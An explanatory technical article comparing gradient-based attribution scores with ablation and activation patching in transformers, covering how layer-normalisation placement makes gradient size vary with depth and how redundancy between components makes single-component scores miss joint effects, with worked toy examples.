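# How redundancy across layers affects gradient-based attribution in transformers

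## What gradient scores and interventions each measure

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, has many internal parts. A toy model may have 20, and a large one several thousand. Researchers who want to explain a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", usually start by asking which parts it depends on. They can test this directly by removing a part and running the model again to see how the behaviour changes, but this takes a new run for every part. The backward pass, which is already used in training, takes much less computation. It works back from the model's output and computes a gradient for every number inside the model, which is the rate at which the output's error changes as that number changes. If gradients picked out the same parts as removal does, one backward pass could replace thousands of runs.

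Ranking a transformer's parts by gradient sometimes gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of removing them. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers and found that the two rankings were only weakly related on average, and unrelated in one of the ten models. Before attributing the mismatch to a flaw in gradients, it helps to know what each ranking measures, because "the gradient" can mean at least four different scores and "the effect of removal" can also mean more than one quantity.

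### The parts of a transformer

A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the central object from then on. The residual stream is a running sum of vectors at each token position. Each layer reads from it and adds to it twice, first through a set of attention heads and then through an MLP block. "Component" here means one attention head or one MLP block.

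An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position $i$, and a key vector and a value vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of query and key gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors with those weights and passes the result through an output matrix:

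$$\text{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The query and key weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output weights determine what it writes.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. In modern models, layer normalisation comes before each block. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Because of that division, how much one component's contribution affects the block depends on how large the rest of the stream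 is.

Two common scores for the model's output are cross-entropy loss and accuracy. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy doesn't change because the correct token is still the most likely one. Accuracy changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient scores have to use the loss or some other smooth quantity. Ye took gradients of the loss but scored removals by the share of sequences that the model got exactly right. This difference in metrics could by itself explain some of the disagreement between the two rankings.

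### Removing or replacing a component

Write $c(x)$ for what a component outputs on prompt $x$, and $M(x)$ for the metric, which might be loss, accuracy or the difference between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers. Write $M(x \mid c \leftarrow v)$ for the metric when an experimenter overwrites the component's output with $v$ and lets all later layers recompute. The three basic interventions differ only in $v$:

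$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:} &\quad M(x \mid c \leftarrow 0) - M(x)\\
\text{mean ablation:} &\quad M(x \mid c \leftarrow \mu_c) - M(x)\\
\text{activation patching:} &\quad M(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x')) - M(x)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the component's average output over a dataset and $x'$ is a contrasting prompt.

The choice of $v$ changes what the experiment is about. Zero ablation takes away everything the component writes, including whatever it writes on every prompt regardless of content. Mean ablation leaves that constant part in place. Activation patching leaves in place everything that the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the Colosseum prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of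 the sentence locates components that store the language, and may leave the recall of the fact untouched. A component that matters equally for both prompts will show no patching effect, however badly the model would do without it. (Which replacement value makes the fairest reference is a dispute of its own.)

Each of the three interventions requires one forward pass per component per prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ablated the 64 MLP blocks of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, one by one on 14 tasks. The model's 4,608 attention heads were too many to ablate this way, so they used a gradient score instead. Dividing a model into finer components requires far more passes. If every neuron at every token position counts as a separate component, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion of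 them for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*.

### Four gradient scores

The crudest score is the weight-gradient norm, which is what Ye used. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in a component's weights. For component $i$ with weights $W_i$ and $N_i$ parameters, averaged over $B = 50$ batches of data,

$$G_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\lVert\nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}_b\rVert_F .$$

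The double bars with subscript $F$ denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the gradient matrix. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_i}$ keeps large MLP matrices from scoring higher just because of their size. For attention heads, the score covers only the value and output weights, not the query and key weights that determine which positions the head attends to. Computing the scores for all components together takes one forward and one backward pass per batch.

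More importantly, the weight-gradient norm leaves out the component's output. Take an output matrix $W$ that turns a vector $u$ into $uW$ at a single position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $u^\top g$. Its norm is $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert$, which does not include $uW$, the vector the component adds to the residual stream. If $W$ were all zeros, zero-ablating the component would change nothing, yet its weight-gradient norm could be large. The norm also has no sign, so it does not distinguish components that help from those that hurt.

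Multiplying the activation by the gradient repairs part of this. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attached an imaginary switch $\xi_h$ to each head, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off, and measured how sensitive the loss is to the switch. By the chain rule this comes to

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{Att}_h(x)^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\text{Att}_h(x)}\right|,$$

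where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. Extending the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ in a straight line down to $\xi_h = 0$ gives an estimate of what zero ablation would do to the loss. A head that outputs nothing now scores zero, as it should. What the score leaves out is any bend in the loss between "on" and "off". The absolute value has a side effect as well. It sits inside the average over prompts so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel, which means a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half scores high even if its average ablation effect is nil. The cost is again one forward and one backward pass.

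Attribution patching applies the same straight-line logic to activation patching. In the form that Kramár and colleagues give, the estimated effect of swapping in the activation from $x'$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_c=\bigl(c(x')-c(x)\bigr)^\top\,\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial c(x)} .$$

Replacing $c(x')$ with a zero vector gives the head score of Michel and colleagues, apart from the sign and the absolute value. So, unlike the weight-gradient norm, these two scores estimate the effects of specific interventions.

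Attribution patching produces estimates for every component from two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares this with patching each head separately in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of four, about 30,000 times less.

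The price is curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the gap between the true patching effect $\Delta_c$ and the estimate as

$$\Delta_c-\hat{\Delta}_c=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\text{higher-order terms},\qquad \delta=c(x')-c(x),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. When the metric is close to linear between the two activations, the gap is small. How often that holds in real language models is an empirical matter, and the record is mixed.

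Integrated gradients deal with curvature by sampling the slope along a path instead of at one end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the method for a network's inputs, and their one-variable example shows the problem it solves. Let $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ climbs from 0 to 1, but all of the climb happens before $x=1$. At $x=2$ the function is flat, so gradient times distance gives an effect of zero. The average slope over the whole path is ½, and ½ times the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. For a component, the corresponding score is

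$$\text{IG}_c=\bigl(c(x')-c(x)\bigr)^\top\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial c}\right|_{c(x)+\alpha(c(x')-c(x))}d\alpha .$$

The gradient can be integrated along two kinds of path, which measure different things. If only one head's activation is moved along the path while the rest of the model starts from its normal state, the integral equals that head's activation-patching effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But each head then needs its own path. Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, at ten steps each. Patching the heads directly takes less computation, so this method makes little sense as a shortcut.

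The version that takes less compute changes all the activations at once. To score connections between components, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the input vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. Five blends were enough, so in principle the gradients take five times as much compute as in attribution patching, however many connections the model has. But because all the activations change together, each score mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with the others, and no longer estimates the effect of patching that component by itself.

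### Three meanings of "causally important"

Interventions have an ambiguity too, and it has nothing to do with approximation. Let $D(S)$ be the damage to a behaviour after an experimenter ablates every component in the set $S$. Then the importance of component $i$ could be any of these:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{removed alone:}&\quad D(\{i\})\\
\text{removed together with the set } S:&\quad D(S\cup\{i\})\\
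\text{removed after } S \text{ is already gone:}&\quad D(S\cup\{i\})-D(S)
\end{aligned}$$

If components contributed independently, the damage from removing a group would equal the sum of the damages from removing each component alone, and removing a given component would do the same damage whether it went first or last. Neither holds when components are redundant. Suppose a behaviour scores 10 and either of two heads, A or B, can produce it in full. Removing either head alone does no damage, but removing both does 10 points of damage. The measured effect of removing B is therefore 0 if A is intact and 10 if A has already been removed, and both results are accurate.

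*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example of this pattern from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. In the example, which illustrates overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time. Either one alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have shattered the bottle if she had missed. Language models have a counterpart in backup heads, which do little in the intact model but take over when an experimenter ablates another head. Ablating one head at a time can find the head that normally performs the function, but it finds the backup only after that head is gone. Mueller notes that researchers had documented preemption in large language models, but that nobody had shown a clean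 case of simultaneous overdetermination in them when he wrote.

Michel and colleagues removed attention heads individually and cumulatively from a translation model and from BERT, an older language model. Most heads in either model could be removed individually without much harm. But when the researchers removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest gradient scores, performance fell sharply after about 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's were gone. They describe a head whose removal has no effect as redundant "given the rest of the model".

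Activation times gradient and attribution patching both start from the intact model and vary one component while leaving the others as they are, so they approximate the effect of removing that component alone. Nanda acknowledges this and calls attribution patching badly suited to studying how several patches interact. In second-order terms, patching $i$ and $j$ together adds a cross term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ that no single-component score contains. When a component ranks near the top by gradient score but near the bottom by single ablation, the gradient may be misleading, or the ablation may have done no damage only because another component could do the same job.

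### Comparing two rankings

Gradient scores and ablation effects come in different units, so researchers often compare only the order in which they put the components. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$. With $n$ components and no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a component's two ranks. Here are five invented components:

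| Component | Gradient rank | Ablation rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. Identical orders would give 1, reversed orders would give −1, and unrelated orders give values scattered around 0. Here the component ranked first by gradient is next to last by ablation, and the one ranked first by ablation is third by gradient. Ye found a similar level of agreement on sorting, where $\rho$ averaged 0.27 over ten models. On reversing sequences, it averaged 0.72.

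The agreement between attribution patching and activation patching varies widely across models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in two models that control robots and finds a $\rho$ of 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5. The method was the same in both, so close agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another.

Spearman's $\rho$ ignores how large the effects are. Swapping the ranks of two components that both do almost nothing lowers it as much as swapping the ranks of the two most important ones. It is also noisy when the list is short. For two unrelated rankings of $n$ items, $\rho$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or about 0.23 for the 20 components in each of Ye's models. The lowest value in any single sorting model, −0.18, is less than one standard deviation from zero, so chance alone could easily produce it.

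## Why gradient size varies with layer

In Ye's sorting models, the average gradient norm of the attention heads was 0.172 in the second of four layers and 0.052 in the last. A gap like this can arise even if the heads in both layers matter equally, because gradient size depends on how many layers lie between a component and the output, and on where the model applies layer normalisation.

### The backward pass through the residual stream

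It is simplest to treat each set of attention heads, and each MLP, as one block. Block $l$ reads a normalised copy of the residual stream $x_l$ and adds its result to the stream:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(\text{LN}(x_l))$$

Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_l$. A small change in $x_l$ reaches $x_{l+1}$ by two routes, directly through the sum and indirectly through the block, so the chain rule gives

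$$g_l=(I+J_l)^\top g_{l+1},\qquad J_l=\frac{\partial F_l(\text{LN}(x_l))}{\partial x_l}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $J_l$ is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to the stream. Applying the rule at every later block gives a product of these brackets, which expands into a sum with one term for each path to the output. A path can pass through or skip each later block, so in a model with $L$ blocks there are $2^{L-l}$ paths from the output of block $l$ to the end.

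A stream made of a single number, with normalisation left out for now, shows the effect. The stream starts at 1 and each of three blocks adds half of its input, so the values are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. If the metric is the final value, the gradient there is 1, and each step back past a block multiplies it by 1.5. The output of block 1 has four paths to the end: straight there (1), through block 2 (0.5), through block 3 (0.5) and through both (0.25). These add up to 2.25, the gradient at that output.

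| Block | Input | Output | Gradient at output | Output × gradient | Drop in final value if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

All three blocks matter equally, since removing any one of them lowers the final value by 1.125. Yet the gradient at block 1's output is 2.25 times the gradient at block 3's. Multiplying each block's output by its gradient gives exactly 1.125, the effect of removing that block, because everything in the example is linear.

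The derivative with respect to a block's weight (the 0.5) is the block's input times the gradient at its output, which is 2.25 for all three blocks. The weight gradient happens to give the blocks equal credit here because a later block's larger input offsets its smaller gradient. Layer normalisation removes this offset by giving every block an input of about the same size. The weight gradients are then roughly proportional to the gradient at each block's output, which in this example is largest for the first block.

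With a slope of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the gradient would shrink on the way back. In a real model the stream is a long vector, and with random weights the part of the gradient that comes back through a block is nearly perpendicular to the part that comes back directly. Their squared lengths roughly add, so the gradient grows whatever the signs of the weights. Training can undo this. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, points out that the identity term sets no lower limit on the gradient's size, because the other terms may cancel part of it.

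### How the stream's growth weakens deep blocks

Models that normalise before each block, as in the equations above, go by the name Pre-LN. For these models the derivative of layer normalisation determines how much gradient each block passes back. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, write it as

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{LN}(x)}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I-\frac{zz^\top}{d}\right)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma}I,$$

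where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries, $z$ is the normalised stream and $d$ is its dimension, in the thousands for a large model. The gradient that returns through a block is therefore smaller by a factor of about $\sigma$, while the gradient that skips the block stays as it is.

The stream's standard deviation tends to rise with depth because every block adds to the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that even an update at right angles to the stream makes it longer. Only updates that consistently point against the stream would keep its length down. This growth has little effect on the next block's computation, since the block receives a normalised copy of the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's magnitude as having little effect in the forward pass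 but mattering in the backward pass.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated the effect for random initial weights. In a Pre-LN model, each MLP adds a constant amount $k$ to the stream's variance $\sigma_l^2$. On the way back it multiplies the average squared gradient by $1+k/\sigma_l^2$, which is the same as $\sigma_{l+1}^2/\sigma_l^2$. Over a run of MLPs from layer $l$ to a later layer $m$, the intermediate terms cancel:

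$$\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert^2}{\lVert g_m\rVert^2}\approx\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_l^2}$$

If the residual stream's standard deviation doubles between two layers, the gradient at the earlier layer is about twice as large as at the later one. In the simplified calculation, attention blocks add variance without changing the squared gradient, so the gradient changes less for a given change in standard deviation. Alekseev compared the theory with a 128-block vision transformer at initialisation. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were usually within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. When tanh-like functions replaced layer normalisation, the gradient grew much faster towards the early layers.

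How the variance grows with depth after training is less settled, and it affects how gradient size changes across layers. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, found that it still grew linearly in a 48-layer Pre-LN model after 100,000 training steps. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained a Pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters and found linear growth only at the start of training, then exponential growth after a few billion tokens. Under linear growth, the gradient keeps rising all the way back to the first layer. Under exponential growth, $1/\sigma^2$ soon becomes so small that deep blocks add almost nothing to the gradient, so it stays nearly flat across the deep layers and rises mainly in the early ones.

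Such deep blocks also do little in the forward direction. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers and found that the layers' Jacobians came closer to the identity as depth increased. They also replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. In the 32-layer model, 14 layers were so close to linear that this raised the loss by no more than 10 percent. Figliolia and Millidge argue that weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights during training, discourages deep blocks from writing larger updates to keep up with the stream.

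### Normalising after the block

The original transformer, and BERT after it, normalised after each addition instead. This arrangement is known as Post-LN:

$$x_{l+1}=\text{LN}(x_l+F_l(x_l)),\qquad g_l=(I+J_l)^\top J_{\text{LN}}^\top\, g_{l+1}$$

$J_{\text{LN}}$, the derivative of layer normalisation, now multiplies the whole gradient, so the factors $1/\sigma$ compound from block to block. If $\sigma$ were 1.2 at each of 24 blocks and nothing else changed the gradient, the gradient would shrink about 80-fold by the time it reached the first block. Li and colleagues observed that $\sigma$ rises above one during training, which explains why the gradient vanishes in the early layers. Compounding can also make the gradient grow, and both Kedia and colleagues and *SiameseNorm* (2026) conclude that Post-LN gradients can vanish or explode exponentially with depth.

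Weak gradients in early layers make deep Post-LN models hard to train. Li and colleagues' 250-million-parameter Post-LN model failed to learn, ending at a perplexity of 1,409, compared with 21.9 for the Pre-LN version. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that modern transformers have replaced Post-LN with other arrangements, most often Pre-LN.

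Some recent models normalise both the input and the output of each block. Kim and colleagues call this Peri-LN and list Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 among its users. Normalising the output limits how much each block can add to the residual stream and also changes the weight gradients. In the last MLP of a Pre-LN model, the gradient of the second weight matrix is proportional to the size of the activation that enters that matrix, so one very large activation produces a very large weight gradient. In a Peri-LN model, the output normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the MLP's output, which tends to rise with that activation, so the gradient stays bounded.

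### Measured gradients by layer

Li and colleagues trained two language models of 130 million parameters identically except for the placement of normalisation. At the beginning of training, gradients were larger in the early layers of the Pre-LN model and in the deep layers of the Post-LN model. Kim and colleagues measured gradients in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their Pre-LN gradients grew towards the early layers at initialisation, and their Post-LN gradients shrank towards the early layers at the end of training, after 30 billion tokens. Peri-LN gradients were close to uniform at both stages. They saw the same trends in models with 400 million and 3.2 billion parameters.

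The Pre-LN slope can persist through training. Kedia and colleagues examined a 64-layer Pre-LN model with 30 billion parameters after 150,000 steps and found that gradient variance still rose towards the early layers, along the hyperbolic curve their theory predicts. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports disproportionately large gradients in the shallow layers of Pre-LN models with 12, 24 and 36 layers, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The gradients were more even when the models combined earlier outputs with learned weights instead of adding them. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports a similar result at a much larger scale, for a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

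Other results suggest that gradient size changes less across layers, or changes in the opposite direction. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) tracks the gradient across individual attention blocks. At tokens with very large activations, nearly always the first token of the text, the gradient grows enormously inside the attention branch. Layer normalisation then compresses it before it rejoins the residual stream, so the stream's gradient norm usually changes little across the block. Weight gradients may still vary more across layers, because the attention weights receive their gradient before this compression.

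Figliolia and Millidge go further and argue that a fast-growing stream weakens the gradients of early layers, especially in models that normalise each block's output. This seems to conflict with the near-uniform gradients that Kim and colleagues measured in Peri-LN models. Both may be right if the learned scales after the output normalisation grow large in some models and not in others, but neither paper tests this. Figliolia and Millidge did observe the reversed slope when they multiplied each block's output by the current size of the stream. Training became unstable, and they report that gradients in later layers can be many orders of magnitude larger than in early ones.

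Whether gradients grow or shrink from early to late layers depends on the architecture, and how steeply they do so depends on both the architecture and the stage of training. The larger early-layer gradients in Ye's models fit the Pre-LN pattern, although Ye doesn't report where those models apply normalisation.

Variation in gradient size with depth need not distort the ranking, since the effect of removal may vary in the same direction. Li and colleagues removed whole layers one at a time from Llama 2 7B, a Pre-LN model, and from BERT-large, a Post-LN model. In Llama, removing a deep layer barely reduced accuracy on a broad knowledge test, while removing an early one reduced it a lot. In BERT, removing early layers did less damage than removing deep ones. Their two 130-million-parameter models, for which they also had gradients, showed the same patterns, and the layers with small gradients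 were mostly the ones that could be removed with little effect. Ye's late heads had small gradients but large ablation effects, and variation in gradient size with depth cannot explain the large effects. Whole layers may, however, behave differently from the single heads inside them.

### Gradient size and attribution

A gradient norm can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. For example, doubling every entry of an attention head's value matrix and halving every entry of its output matrix leaves the head's computation unchanged. But it halves the gradient with respect to the value matrix and doubles the gradient with respect to the output matrix. Weight times gradient stays the same for both matrices, as does the head's output times its gradient. These products can therefore cancel differences in scale that affect gradient norms.

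Researchers who prune networks, that is, remove parts of them to save computation, have used such products for decades. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) group many of their scores under the name synaptic saliency:

$$S(\theta)=\frac{\partial\mathcal{R}}{\partial\theta}\odot\theta$$

Tanaka and colleagues proved a conservation law for the scores $\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \theta} \odot \theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss or another function of the output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For any hidden neuron, the scores of the incoming parameters, including the bias, add up to the same total as the scores of the outgoing ones. For a ReLU neuron, the totals must be equal because multiplying all the incoming parameters by a positive number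 and dividing the outgoing ones by it leaves the network's output unchanged.

Under a second law, which covers the whole network, any set of parameters that exactly separates the input from the output has the same total score. In a simple fully connected network without biases, each layer is such a set, so every layer has the same total, and the average score per parameter is inversely proportional to the number of parameters in the layer. If one layer has 1,000 weights and another has 10,000, the average score in the second is a tenth of that in the first, regardless of what the two layers do.

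A pruning algorithm that scores all parameters once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones will therefore remove most of them from the largest layer. It may empty that layer, after which the network can't be trained. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse. They avoided it by using scores that are always positive and pruning in many small steps, rescoring after each one. As a layer shrinks, its fixed total score is spread over fewer parameters, so their average score rises and the algorithm removes more from other layers.

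The laws require continuous activation functions whose output scales in proportion to their input, as ReLU's does when the input is multiplied by a positive number. The second law also requires a set of parameters that every path from input to output must cross. A transformer block meets neither condition, because layer normalisation discards the scale of its input and the residual stream bypasses the block.

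In a Pre-LN model, the loss of scale leads to a different law. Stretching the stream doesn't change its normalised copy, so $J_l x_l=0$, and the equations for $x_{l+1}$ and $g_l$ combine into

$$x_{l+1}^\top g_{l+1}=x_l^\top g_l+F_l^\top g_{l+1}.$$

The last term is block $l$'s output times its gradient. Pre-LN models usually normalise the stream once more before the output, which makes $x^\top g$ zero after the last block. The signed scores of all the blocks and the initial embedding, summed over all token positions, therefore add up to zero unless the researcher freezes layer normalisation during the backward pass. Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$, so the sum is not exactly zero in practice. Output times gradient can put blocks at different depths on a common scale, but the scores don't divide the model's output into shares.

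In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar identified a related failure in vision transformers, where uneven gradient flow keeps attributions from adding up to the model's output. They cut or rescaled some backward paths without changing the forward pass, which improved gradient-based explanations of image inputs across eight architectures. They scored parts of images rather than heads or MLPs, but the result suggests that multiplying by the activation doesn't fully correct an unbalanced gradient.

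### Correcting scores for size and for depth

Ye's division by $\sqrt{N}$ corrects for component size because the norm of a gradient with $N$ entries of similar size grows as $\sqrt{N}$. The result reflects the typical size of one entry, which depends on the gradient that reaches the component's output and so still varies with depth. In Ye's models, all 16 heads have the same number of parameters, so the division shrinks their scores by the same factor and can't change their order. It only changes the scores of the four MLPs relative to those of the heads.

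Michel and colleagues normalised scores within each layer to account for depth. They divided each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, a method they took from earlier work on pruning. Suppose one layer has two heads with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and another has two with 0.08 and 0.06. After the division, the scores in both layers are 0.8 and 0.6. This removes an error if the tenfold difference came from the backward pass, but it hides a real difference if the heads in the first layer mattered ten times as much. We can't tell which is the case from the scores alone.

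Layers sometimes differ greatly in importance. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in a single layer of their translation model, performance fell little or not at all for most layers. Doing the same in the last layer of attention from the output sentence to the input sentence lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from about 36. Within-layer normalisation gives that layer the same sum of squared scores as any other. It is a reasonable way to pick the weakest heads in each layer, but a poor way to find the layer that a behaviour depends on.

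### Pruning heads by gradient norm in 2026

Bare gradient norms are still in use. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) score each head by multiplying the norms of the gradients with respect to its query, key and value weights. They use gradients of the size of the model's output vector rather than of the loss, though they note that the loss would also work. The algorithm removes the head with the lowest score, recomputes all the gradients on the smaller model, and repeats. Ranking all 144 heads of a standard BERT model this way takes 144 rounds of backward passes, whereas scoring them all just once takes a single round.

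Guo and Sheridan rescore the remaining heads between removals because removing one head changes the gradients of others, including heads in other layers. They show this directly for the query weights. Each new score therefore reflects the earlier removals, unlike a ranking computed from the intact model.

On a task of classifying financial news by sentiment, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 90.1 percent when only about a fifth of its heads were left. RoBERTa stayed close to its original accuracy with about 70 percent of its heads. Ranking heads for removal by gradient norm worked better overall than removing them at random, and better than ranking them by how sharply each head focuses its attention. Accuracy collapsed quickly when the highest-scoring heads were removed first, so gradient norms carry information about which heads matter in these models.

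The score has no correction for depth. All three norms contain the gradient that arrives at the head's output, and multiplying them doesn't cancel it. If depth had dominated the scores, the algorithm would have removed all the heads from some layers. In BERT the surviving heads were spread across the layers, while in RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa the share of surviving heads varied from layer to layer. Guo and Sheridan didn't compare their method with ranking heads once by the same gradient norms, or with activation times gradient, so it's unclear how much of its success comes from the score and how much from the rescoring.

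## How redundancy changes gradients and ablation effects

Redundancy is one reason removing a component changes the scores of the others. It can also make a component's gradient score too low or too high compared with the damage from ablating that component. Two examples small enough to check by hand show how.

### When either component is enough

Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of two components, each equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 after ablation, and let the behaviour's score be

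$$f(a,b)=a+b-ab.$$

This is the logical OR written as a polynomial. It equals 1 if at least one component is on and 0 if both are off. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}=1-b,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}=1-a.$$

In the intact model $a=b=1$, so both gradients are zero. As with the interchangeable heads A and B earlier, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both causes a drop of 1.

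The gradient gives an exact estimate of single ablation here. For a fixed $b$, the function is a straight line in $a$, so activation times gradient, $a(1-b)$, always equals the effect of removing $a$. If $b$ were 0.7 and $a$ were 1, both would be 0.3. A researcher who checked the gradient scores against single ablations would find complete agreement and would discard both components. A more accurate estimate of single ablation wouldn't help, because the true value is also zero. The weight-gradient norm wouldn't help either, because no gradient reaches either component's output.

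The joint effect appears only in the second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b=-1$. Setting both components to zero changes each by −1, so the cross term is $(-1)(-1)(-1)=-1$, which is the whole drop in the score. Integrated gradients also recovers the joint effect if both activations move together. Along the path $a=b=t$, the slope for each component is $1-t$, which averages ½ between 0 and 1, so each component scores ½. These scores combine each component's own effect with its interactions, which is a drawback for estimating single ablations but an advantage here.

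### When the model has margin to spare

Now suppose that four components contribute to a margin $m$, and that the model answers correctly when the margin is positive:

$$m=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+w_4x_4-3.5$$

Components 1, 2 and 3 each have weight 0.5 and input 2, so each contributes 1. Component 4 has weight 4 and input 0.5, so it contributes 2. The margin is therefore 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. With the logistic loss $\mathcal{L}=\ln(1+e^{-m})$, the gradient with respect to a weight is

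$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{x_i}{1+e^{m}}\approx-0.18\,x_i.$$

| Component | Weight | Input | Contribution | Size of weight gradient | Size of weight × gradient | Margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.5 |

Ranking components by weight gradient puts component 4 last, although it is the only one whose removal makes the answer wrong. The gradient does not account for the size of the weight, so components with large inputs and small weights rank too high. Weight times gradient is proportional to the contribution, so ranking by it restores the correct order.

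A larger margin makes the disagreement worse. If the bias were −4.5, the margin would be 0.5, and removing any one of the four components would make the answer wrong, so ablation would rank them all equal. With the actual bias of −3.5, the margin is 1.5, and removing any one of components 1 to 3 still leaves the answer correct. Their ablation scores therefore fall to zero, while their weight gradients remain the largest.

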